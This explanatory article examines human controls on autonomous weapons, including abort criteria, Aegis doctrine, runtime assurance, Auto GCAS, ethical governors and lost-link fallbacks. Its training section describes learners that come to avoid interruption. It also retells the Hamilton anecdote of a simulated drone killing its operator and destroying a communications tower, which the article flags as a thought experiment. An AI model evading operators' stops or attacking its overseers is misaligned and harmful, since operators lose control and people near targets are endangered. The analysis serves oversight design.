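# Preset responses, abort criteria and disablement as human controls on autonomous weapons

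## How a weapon can be controlled after it is activated

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Once it is activated, its sensors detect heat, radar signals, shape or movement, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of a class of targets. If the readings match the profile, the weapon attacks. The person who activated the weapon knows what kind of object it should strike, but not which one it will strike, or when or where.

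People can control an autonomous weapon after activation through limits and reactions they built into it beforehand, or by keeping a means of stopping it. A preset response is an action people choose in advance for the weapon to take when a stated condition holds. An abort criterion is a condition that requires a person or the weapon to call off an attack or a whole mission. Disablement makes the weapon unable to attack, either temporarily or permanently.

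### Which weapons count

The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists mines, automatic close-range defences against missiles and some loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until they find something to attack. The definition excludes drones that a pilot steers from a distance, missiles that lock on to a target someone has picked, and software that only proposes targets to an officer.

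The United States classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous according to who selects the target. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, explained the rule in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person chooses a target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, and autonomous if the person only activates it and the weapon selects the target. The difference can be small. The CBU-105, for example, is an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition finds its own vehicle. Work classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, the family to which the CBU-105 belongs, as autonomous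 weapons.

A weapon that has only a class of targets and an area to search is an easier case. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a draft from the expert group there, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon stays in the category even though an operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair added that this holds for a category of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack. (The talks go on: the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 gave them another two years, as reported in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).)

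### From activation to effect

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates the sequence. It spends up to two hours searching a 10 km by 10 km area for enemy radars. When it finds one, it dives from 900 metres at 60 metres a second, so the dive lasts 15 seconds.

The munition and its figures are made up, but similar weapons exist. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes one of them, IAI's Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy can fly into a designated area without prior intelligence on where any radar stands. It circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dives on a match. Another, the American LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), compared with 100 square kilometres for the invented munition.

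People make many of the choices before take-off. Sari notes that, for the Harpy, they have already judged that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library of signatures and set the level of confidence required for a match. For the invented munition, they also draw the square, set the two-hour limit and load any preset responses. Its mission limits are the bounds on target types, area, duration and number of attacks.

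Once the munition is activated and begins its two-hour search, a person with a working radio link could call it back, shrink its search area or switch it off, if the designers built in those commands. Under this kind of control, called supervised operation, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use work under real-time supervision, though it adds that armed forces have used mines under far looser constraints. It also says that current trends, including loitering munitions for offensive use, are weakening the existing restrictions. Supervision requires a communications link, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists operations where communications are poor or absent as an expected use of autonomous weapons. An operator may be unable to reach the weapon in those conditions.

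The munition selects a target when a signal matches the library closely enough. Selection starts the engagement, which is one attack on one target and lasts until the weapon takes effect. Before selection, there is no particular object to check. Sari points out that people can know mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle. If the munition sends an alert at selection, an operator could veto the dive.

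Lawyers disagree over whether an attack begins when the weapon is activated. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that it does, and wants users to be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it. The answer affects which acts legally count as cancelling an attack. The engagement is a more convenient unit than the attack for describing how the weapon works.

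The weapon then dives. The profile and the preset responses stay as people set them, and some of those responses can still end the attack. The Harpy, for example, aborts if the radar stops emitting. A person can also order an abort if the link holds and the order arrives within the 15 seconds. Once the warhead detonates, there is nothing left to control. If it fails to detonate, a live munition is left on the ground, and people have to rely on it being able to disable itself.

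The munition can spend 480 times as long searching as diving. Nearly all of the time in which a person might step in therefore comes before there is a particular target to judge.

### Limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and a person in the loop of events

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sorted the available controls into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human–machine interaction during use. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that these three categories were widely accepted and that a summary by the chair of the Geneva talks contained a similar list.

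People set limits on the weapon before launch, through its design or its settings. These limits cover what it may attack, where and for how long, and how much explosive force it can deliver. They also include fail-safe mechanisms.

Armed forces can limit a weapon's environment by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, or by putting up barriers and warning signs on land, to keep protected people and objects out of the weapon's reach. Some environments already contain few of them. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, lay anchored to the ocean floor and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, with no human oversight after activation. Work judged the risk of a wrong target extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The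 invented munition lacks these safeguards over inhabited land. Nobody can fence off 100 square kilometres, and a person walking at 5 km an hour can cross the square in two hours.

Human–machine interaction is the remaining control when the first two kinds of limit prove wrong or insufficient. An operator monitors the weapon through an interface and can veto or override its choice of target, abort its task or deactivate it. Puscas describes the interface as the means of intervening when other controls falter or when changes on the ground make the planning outdated.

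How much human supervision a weapon needs after activation is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone can be enough in most combat, because a target's legal protection can change while the weapon's target profile stays the same. A warship remains a military object by its nature, but a bridge may be a lawful target in the morning and not in the afternoon, while looking the same to a sensor. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

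Work, by contrast, argued that a blanket requirement for live supervision, with the power to deactivate in every case, would be "neither realistic nor desirable". His example is the CBU-105, whose 40 small munitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising each of them would take 40 operators. That is a fair point about a weapon that almost immediately hits vehicles a person has already picked as a group. The argument is much weaker for a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres, and a case from CNAS itself supports the opposite view. LOCAAS did well in its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially as the area or duration of the search increased. A data link could have let an operator intervene, at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. Work also accepts that the need for supervision depends on time and area, so the two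 camps differ less over the hypothetical munition than their general statements suggest.

Preset responses, abort criteria and disablement do not correspond one-to-one with the categories in this scheme. Boulanin and colleagues place fail-safe mechanisms under limits on the weapon, since users adjust them before activation. Their examples are a weapon that stops, destroys itself or returns to a set area when it strays outside its bounds or malfunctions. All of these are preset responses, and self-destruction is also disablement. A person's decision to abort or deactivate belongs to human–machine interaction. A timer that destroys the hypothetical munition is therefore a limit on the weapon, while an operator destroying it by radio is human–machine interaction, even though the result is the same. The scheme sorts controls by who or what acts, and when, so sorting them by result takes a second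 set of distinctions.

### Limit, response, abort, disablement

Discussions of human control often run four things together. The invented munition can have all of them.

| Control | What it settles | In the invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limit | What the weapon may do | It may attack one enemy radar, inside the square, within two hours |
| Preset response | What the weapon does if a stated condition holds | If the radar stops transmitting, the munition leaves its dive and resumes the search |
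| Abort | The end of one engagement or mission before its effect | An operator sees a bus pull up beside the radar and calls off the dive |
| Disablement | Whether the weapon can attack at all | A command locks the fuze, so that the warhead cannot go off |

A mission limit by itself does not specify what the weapon does when it reaches the limit. A munition limited to two hours could then fly home, ditch in a field or blow itself up. To settle this, people need a preset response, which has three parts: a condition (here, the end of the two hours), a monitor that checks whether the condition holds, and a fallback action that the weapon takes instead of its mission. The limit is only as reliable as these parts. For example, a munition confined to a square will stay within the wrong square if its navigation is off by 3 km.

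An aborted munition is still live, and unless the order also ended its mission, it may select another radar a minute later. A disabled munition cannot attack, but it can still cause harm. Locking the fuze halfway through the dive stops the warhead from exploding, but the airframe still hits whatever is below at 60 metres a second. An operator who sees a bus near the target therefore needs an abort that turns the munition away, while one who learns that the whole area is full of civilians needs to end the mission and disable the weapon. The law of armed conflict can require a person to cancel an attack, but they can do so only if the weapon has a suitable mechanism.

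Disablement comes in several forms. In self-destruction, a built-in mechanism automatically destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation needs no separate mechanism because it occurs when a vital part, usually the battery, is permanently exhausted.

One device can belong under more than one of these headings. If a timer blows up the hypothetical munition after two hours, it enforces a mission limit and also disables the weapon by self-destruction. If the same timer instead signals the autopilot to fly the munition home, the time limit is the same, but the weapon is not disabled and somebody must receive a live warhead. The response to a silent radar also belongs under two headings, since it is a preset response whose fallback action is an abort, with no person involved.

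Using one timer both to end the search and to trigger self-destruction saves weight and money, but it means a single fault can disable both functions. If the timer stops, the munition keeps searching after its two hours have passed and does not self-destruct.

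## Preset responses: conditions, monitors and fallback actions

A timer is the simplest monitor a weapon can carry, because it only measures elapsed time. Most preset responses depend on something harder to measure, such as the speed of an approaching object, whether a radar has stopped transmitting, or the distance to the edge of the search area. In every case, people have to set a threshold, the reading at which the weapon switches from its mission to the fallback action.

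The effect of an abort condition depends heavily on its threshold. Suppose the hypothetical radar-hunting munition aborts its 15-second dive once the radar has been silent for a set time. If the threshold is half a second, a radar whose beam turns away for a second at a time will escape every attack. If it is ten seconds, the munition will hit a radar whose crew switched it off nine seconds before impact. People have to choose the threshold before they know which radar the munition will find.

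### Hand-written rules in the Aegis system

Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. It connects a ship's radars to its missiles, guns and jammers, and it can defend the ship automatically. Crews control what it does automatically through "doctrine", which Bath (2020) defines in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* as a collection of rules for how the system responds to sensor information.

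A single rule is called a doctrine statement and has an if-then form. The Navy keeps the real ones secret, but an invented example would be "if an object is within 30 km, flies below 100 metres, closes at more than 250 metres a second and returns no friendly identification signal, then fire." At that speed, the object covers 30 km in two minutes. Each part of the condition is a number or category that the computer can look up, so people exercise all the judgement beforehand, when they write the statement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification, refers to operators inserting doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

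Paul Scharre, who watched a demonstration at the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how far a crew can automate firing under these statements. In most modes, a person still has to approve the shot. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at anything that meets an active statement unless the crew stops it with a fire-inhibit switch. CNAS adds that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

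The preset response in Auto-Special is to open fire, whereas search weapons such as LOCAAS hold fire unless an object matches their library. A search weapon with an incomplete library misses a target, but a ship with incomplete doctrine may fail to shoot at the missile that sinks it. Crews therefore have a strong incentive to write broad doctrine statements when they expect an attack.

A doctrine statement also tests the system's record of an object, not the object itself. Bath calls this record a track. It includes all the information the system holds about one object, such as its position, speed, type and identity. A track can become corrupted when objects fly close together or move unpredictably, or when data from other ships arrives late. If the computer assigns one aircraft's identification signal to its neighbour, the rule above may fire on the wrong aircraft even if the rule itself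 has no fault.

Some systems recompute their conditions during the operation. C-RAM defends bases by shooting down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a speaker at a meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate the zones in which it may fire. The speaker reported no incident of collateral damage in 11 years. That is a good record, though C-RAM runs for limited periods over a fixed site, and an aircraft missing from the flight data would not change the zones. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome, which does a similar job, had at times misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

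How much a crew can correct after delivery is debatable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. Doctrine is a partial exception, since sailors can rewrite a threshold at sea, but they cannot add a condition about something the sensors do not measure.

Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, proposed using hand-written rules much more extensively. A computer would check and enforce the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell forces when they may fight, because people in missile defence have time only to override. The proposal assumes that officers can express these orders as conditions on data, which is plausible for "do not fire outside this sector" but much less plausible for an order that depends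 on an opponent's intentions.

### Runtime assurance

Doctrine statements suit a system whose behaviour engineers can list in advance, which they cannot do for a controller built around a neural network, because its commands result from training. Runtime assurance lets such a controller run the system most of the time, with a simple override as a backup. The best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the late 1990s, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that machine learning has made it more important.

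A Simplex system has a complex controller that carries out the mission and a backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor compares the system's state with a boundary, and a switch hands control to the backup before the system crosses it. Finding the boundary is the difficult part. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain this with a car driving at a wall. The car breaks no rule until it touches the wall, but at 100 miles an hour and two feet away, it will crash whatever the driver does. The *safe set* therefore contains only the states from which the backup, here full braking, can keep the car off the wall for good.

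The car is within the boundary if the square of its speed does not exceed twice the braking deceleration times the distance left (v² ≤ 2ad). If the brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres remain, the limit is 20 metres per second. At 21 metres per second, the car has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

The switching condition is then:

> If F(x, u) lies in S, carry out u. Otherwise carry out b.

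Here x is the present state, u is the complex controller's command, F(x, u) is the state that command would produce one time step later, S is the safe set and b is the backup's command. The test checks the next state because switching after the system has left S would be too late. If the system starts in S and the backup never takes it out of S, it always stays in S. The proof requires no assumption about u, so it holds even if the complex controller issues the worst possible commands.

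The invented munition could use this to stay in its 10 km square. Suppose it cruises at 30 metres a second and needs 150 metres to turn away from a boundary it is facing. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to trigger the turn at 180 metres, because if the munition flew on from 179 metres, it would have only 149 left at the next check. The extra 30 metres is a standard kind of margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the safe region according to how fast the state can change in one time step. Navigation error needs its own margin, and an error of 3 km would take 3 km off every side, leaving a 4 km square to search.

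Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the computer simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. Advance calculation leaves little to compute in flight, but it becomes intractable for complicated systems. It also tends to produce a safe set that is too small, so the backup interrupts unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the low-compute checks are still only as good as the mathematical certificates they rely on. Simulation handles a changing environment better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

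Simulation also means that engineers need not verify the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a monitor checks each proposed plan at run time and the system keeps the last plan that passed. Neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s under this scheme, and the aircraft did not collide even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

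The system also needs a rule for when the backup returns control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the complex controller may repeat the same command, and control can switch rapidly between the two. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum "dwell time", until the system has settled. On a weapon, the rule could also require an operator's consent before the attack resumes.

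Several preset responses can also apply at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design in which separate monitors watch for the ground, other aircraft and forbidden zones, and the system responds to the most urgent danger first. An aircraft might therefore enter a forbidden zone as it climbs away from a hillside. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take a lot of money and time. The same conflict arises when the munition pulls out of a dive near the edge of the square, and people have to decide beforehand which limit it may break.

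*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only while the backup and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. A more serious restriction for weapons is that someone must define the boundary as a quantity the system can measure, such as altitude, position, time or fuel. The system cannot measure whether the people around a radar are civilians, so runtime assurance can keep a munition inside its assigned area much more reliably than it can make each strike there lawful.

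### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented military use of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16. The complex controller here is the pilot, who can lose consciousness in a hard turn or fixate on a target and fly a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk reports that before Auto GCAS was introduced, the US Air Force's F-16s had 34 such accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004.

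Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed recovery maneuver. When that path, with a buffer, would hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

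According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers required the collision avoidance system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem that supplies it has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

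The designers also measured what counts as interference. They expressed the timing of a recovery as the time left, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

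Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same numbers as a minimum. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this type. Lockheed Martin and AFRL both helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out the times it should have acted but did not. Still, it is hard to explain how an aircraft with an unconscious pilot could recover without it. The record has evidently persuaded other operators, since Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit the system to two of its jet types.

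A preset response may not work if the computer it depends on fails. A Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS disappeared over the sea in January 2026, and lawmakers pressed the air force to install the system faster. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the loss, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the absence of Auto GCAS, because it takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

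A weapon's designers can copy the structure of Auto GCAS more easily than they can match its success, because Auto GCAS deals with fixed, mapped terrain and pulling up is nearly always the right response. People and vehicles near a target move and are not on any map, and the right response may differ from one attack to the next.

### Arkin's governor and adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to use the same kind of override to enforce the laws of war. He described the result with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). They took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which closes a valve when the engine runs too fast. Their governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

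The governor converts sensor readings into statements such as "the target is a combatant" and checks them against stored constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking cultural property. Others are obligations, which come from the mission's orders and require force against a particular kind of target. The robot may fire only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation applies. If the attack meets both conditions, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military value of the target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

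Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario was based on a 2006 episode in which American forces in Afghanistan held their fire on Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone found the fighters in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the attack because a prohibition covered the site. In another scenario, the governor permitted an attack after choosing a weapon and a release point that limited the damage. These were scripted demonstrations of the logic, and the software supplied the cemetery's location and the fighters' identities. The runs therefore provided no evidence about how often a real drone would get those facts right.

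The ethical adaptor, which Arkin and Ulam presented in *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), restricts a system's weapons after attacks that do more damage than expected. It keeps a number that they call guilt, which rises when the damage observed after a strike exceeds the governor's estimate and cannot fall during the mission. As guilt passes successive thresholds, the adaptor withdraws classes of weapon, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it withdraws them all. In a simulated mission, the adaptor withdrew a drone's heaviest weapons after a strike did more harm than the system had estimated. After another such strike, the drone could no longer attack.

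The adaptor's counter is a sensible idea, though the name "guilt" overstates what it is. When an estimate has just proved wrong, the next one deserves less trust. The adaptor is also easy to verify, since it only adds and compares, but it does nothing until somebody has suffered unexpected harm.

Both devices depend on correct perception. If the drone's software labels a wedding party as a group of fighters, the governor checks the label, finds no violation and lets the attack proceed. If the camera then misses the bodies, the guilt variable does not rise. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lacked the sensing needed to tell civilians from combatants.

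Arkin replied to such critics that a robot need not be perfect, only better than soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes break the rules on purpose. The comparison is fair, but it does not answer this objection. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentified targets, and people had made most of those errors. A governor given the same misidentifications would have allowed the attacks. It is most useful where the protected site is already on a map, like the cemetery. In those cases it resembles Auto GCAS, with a list of protected sites in place of the terrain.

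### False alarms and the off switch

Even a monitor with good perception will sometimes miss a hazard or stop a sound engagement. Moving the threshold for stopping usually reduces one error and increases the other. Because hazards are rare, mistaken stops can far outnumber useful ones.

Take a monitor that catches 99% of hazardous engagements and gives a false alarm in 1% of sound ones, and suppose that one engagement in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 engagements:

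| | Hazardous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| The monitor stops | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| The monitor lets through | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

The monitor lets only one hazardous engagement go ahead, but 999 of its 1,098 stops, or about 91%, are false. Stopping that one too would barely change the share of false stops. To make half of the stops genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1%.

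The share of stops that are genuine also depends on where people use the weapon. If one engagement in 100 is hazardous, the same monitor stops 990 hazardous and 990 sound ones, so half of its stops are genuine. The monitor would therefore look far more trustworthy in a test in a crowded setting than it would to a crew in open desert.

The monitor looks even worse to an individual user. Over 100 engagements at the original rates, a user has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one false stop and about a 9% chance of seeing at least one genuine stop. Most users would only see the monitor stop attacks that should have gone ahead. A genuine stop is also hard to recognise, because the harm it prevents never happens.

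Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one fighter pilot thought a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. The designers took this problem seriously enough to rank not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. They also found that an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

A less sensitive monitor can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% but lets the monitor catch only 90% of hazards. If users never switch it off, it stops 90 of the 100 hazardous engagements. The more sensitive monitor stops 99 if it is always on, but fewer than 90 if users switch it off for more than about 9% of engagements without regard to the danger. In practice, users might be most likely to switch it off when they feel under pressure, which could also be when mistakes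 are most likely.

Users will accept more false alarms when the fallback does little harm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft with lifts, whose doors may reopen needlessly many times because people can always take the stairs. The invented munition is closer to the lift if a false stop only sends it back to searching with an hour of flight left. A ship under missile attack has no second chance, so a commander could reasonably accept the 91% for the munition but reject it for the ship.

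Designers can reduce the consequences of a false alarm by making the fallback milder. For example, a munition could climb away and prompt the operator for a decision rather than destroy itself. That works only while the operator can answer, so a lost link requires its own preset response. None of these figures covers a condition that nobody wrote a rule for, since the monitor does not measure it.

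### Keeping the monitor outside the learned component

A single neural network trained both to find targets and to recognise when it should stop would lack much of what makes runtime assurance dependable. It would save hardware, though, and might learn subtle warning signs that no engineer would think to write down.

A separate monitor is easier to verify than stopping behavior that the network has learned, which may change with every retraining. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can check a safety filter without considering how the main controller works, and need not repeat the check when that controller changes.

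Separation also reduces shared errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component gives little protection against design faults shared by the copies, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or sensors. If the targeting software misidentifies a bus as a radar vehicle, a monitor that reads the same software's output will repeat the mistake. A monitor that checks for radar emissions with its own sensor could still stop the attack. Separate software is not enough if both parts rely on one satellite-navigation receiver that an enemy can jam.

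Training creates another difficulty, because a system can learn from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, analyses this problem in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. The paper gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, where the reward is higher. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The lost time lowers the average reward for going outside, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it that, and the robot needs no concept of a person or a switch to learn it.

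The same could happen to a weapon in training. Suppose a simulated drone earns one point for each radar it destroys, and operators abort half of its approaches from the north because a town lies there. The northern route then appears to be worth half a point and the southern route a full point, so the drone learns to prefer the south. That lesson is harmless, but if operators abort only when the drone sends them a clear picture of the target, training will favour approaches in which it sends poor pictures.

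Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether a learner qualifies depends on how it updates its estimates. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, qualifies. It values a step by the best action available afterwards, so an interruption does not lower the value. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, even if an interruption imposed it. Sarsa does not qualify as it stands, but they showed how to modify it so that it does.

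The proof has limits that matter for weapons. It describes the behavior a learner reaches after unlimited training, and it requires enough uninterrupted trials for the software to learn from. It also assumes that an interruption takes effect when somebody orders it, so engineers still have to build a stop button that works, even though a well-chosen training method can remove a reason for the software to work around it.

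A widely repeated story illustrates the same worry. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's occasional refusals lost it points. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

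Hamilton afterwards said that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible. It is therefore no evidence of how any drone has behaved. (Lockheed Martin's page on Auto GCAS quotes the same officer praising that system, in which the override is separate from the pilot it overrides.)

It is useful as a thought experiment for testing a design. Both of the drone's tactics depend on software that can fire when no approval has arrived. Penalties in training make some uses of that ability less rewarding but do not remove it. If a separate circuit keeps the weapon locked until it receives a valid approval, destroying the tower does not enable the drone to attack. The lock has to be in a part that training cannot alter. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested a similar division, in which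 a weapon might learn in some functions while fixed limits, in software or physically in the hardware, constrain the others.

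## What the weapon does when it loses contact

A lock that prevents attacks until an operator approves them would have stopped the drone in Hamilton's story, but it would also let an enemy disarm the drone by blocking the approval. If designers let the drone attack without approval, an enemy can't protect the target by blocking the signal, but the operator also loses the ability to protect people near the target.

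Lost link is the failure of the communication channel between the weapon and its operator. It can be caused by hills, software faults, broken antennas or jamming, in which an enemy transmits noise on the link's frequencies. When the link fails, the weapon carries out the preset response people chose for this case. Human control depends on this choice more than on any other preset response, because it takes effect when nobody can correct it and because an enemy can trigger it on purpose. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and human–machine interaction. Human–machine interaction ends when the link is lost, leaving only the limits people had already placed on the weapon and its environment.

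### When a link counts as lost

A receiver often cannot distinguish jamming from a signal blocked by a hill, but it can measure how long it has gone without a message. In a simple design, the ground station sends a short signal every second, and a monitor on the weapon counts the time since the last valid one. People have to decide how many seconds without a valid signal count as lost contact. Radio links often drop out briefly, for example when an aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna, so a very short threshold would keep interrupting the mission.

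A less obvious drawback of a long threshold is that the weapon may strike before it registers a lost link. Suppose the invented munition treats the link as lost after 30 seconds without contact. Its dive takes only 15 seconds, so if the link fails as the dive begins, the munition reaches the ground before the monitor registers the loss. The operator may send an abort order that never arrives, and has no way of knowing this. With a threshold of three seconds, the preset response would still trigger if the link failed in the first 12 seconds of the dive. It would make sense to use the long threshold during the search and the short one during the dive.

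The link also consists of an uplink, which carries orders to the munition, and a downlink, which carries pictures back, and either can fail separately. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still order an abort but cannot see whether there is a reason for one. Losing only the uplink is worse, because the operator may see a bus pull up beside the radar and be unable to order an abort. Jamming tends to cause uplink failure because it most affects the receiver where the jamming signal is strongest, and the munition's receiver is closer to the enemy than the operator's.

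### Six fallback actions

Crews usually program uncrewed aircraft to fly back to base after losing the link, since they can regain control there over a short, direct radio path. Procedures vary widely between aircraft and missions, though, and a weapon designed for a single flight may have no way to land. The main options are these:

| Fallback action | What it protects | What it risks | What human control remains |
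|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter and retry | The mission, if the interruption is short | Flying time, and exposure to air defences | Full control if the link returns, and none until then |
| Return | The weapon, and people in the target area | A live warhead over friendly ground, on a route that depends on navigation | The crew may regain control near base |
| Land or ditch | People further along the flight path | Anyone underneath, and capture of the weapon | None in flight; somebody may have to make the warhead safe |
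| Self-destruct | Secrets, and people who might later find a live munition | People below, and the loss of a sound weapon to a false alarm | None, and nobody can reverse it |
| Continue to an approved target | The attack under way | Harm from changes at the target since the approval | The earlier choice of target, and any abort condition the weapon can check |
| Continue searching for new targets | The whole mission | Attacks on objects that no person has assessed | Mission limits and other preset responses |

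Suppose the invented munition loses its link ten minutes into its two-hour search. Loitering makes sense at first if the setting also prevents the munition from firing. Without that restriction, it would still be searching the square as it loitered. The munition might circle for ten minutes and climb, in case a hill is blocking the signal. If a jammer covers the whole area, the munition could keep trying to reconnect until its battery runs out, so people still have to choose what it does after loitering.

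To return, the munition must keep energy in reserve. If the launch site is 36 km away, the flight home takes 20 minutes at the munition's cruising speed of 30 metres a second. A battery that lasts two hours over the square would then allow only an hour and 40 minutes of searching. The launch crew also need a way to receive an armed aircraft that may not be responding to their signals.

Ditching requires less planning for energy but more for where the munition comes down. A lake at the centre of the square would never be more than about 7 km away, or four minutes' flight. The munition still has to find the lake, and if a jammer blocks satellite navigation as well as the link, it could come down in a village instead. Self-destruction works without navigation, but at 900 metres over inhabited land it scatters debris on anyone below. It is also a drastic response to a radio fault that might clear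 in a minute.

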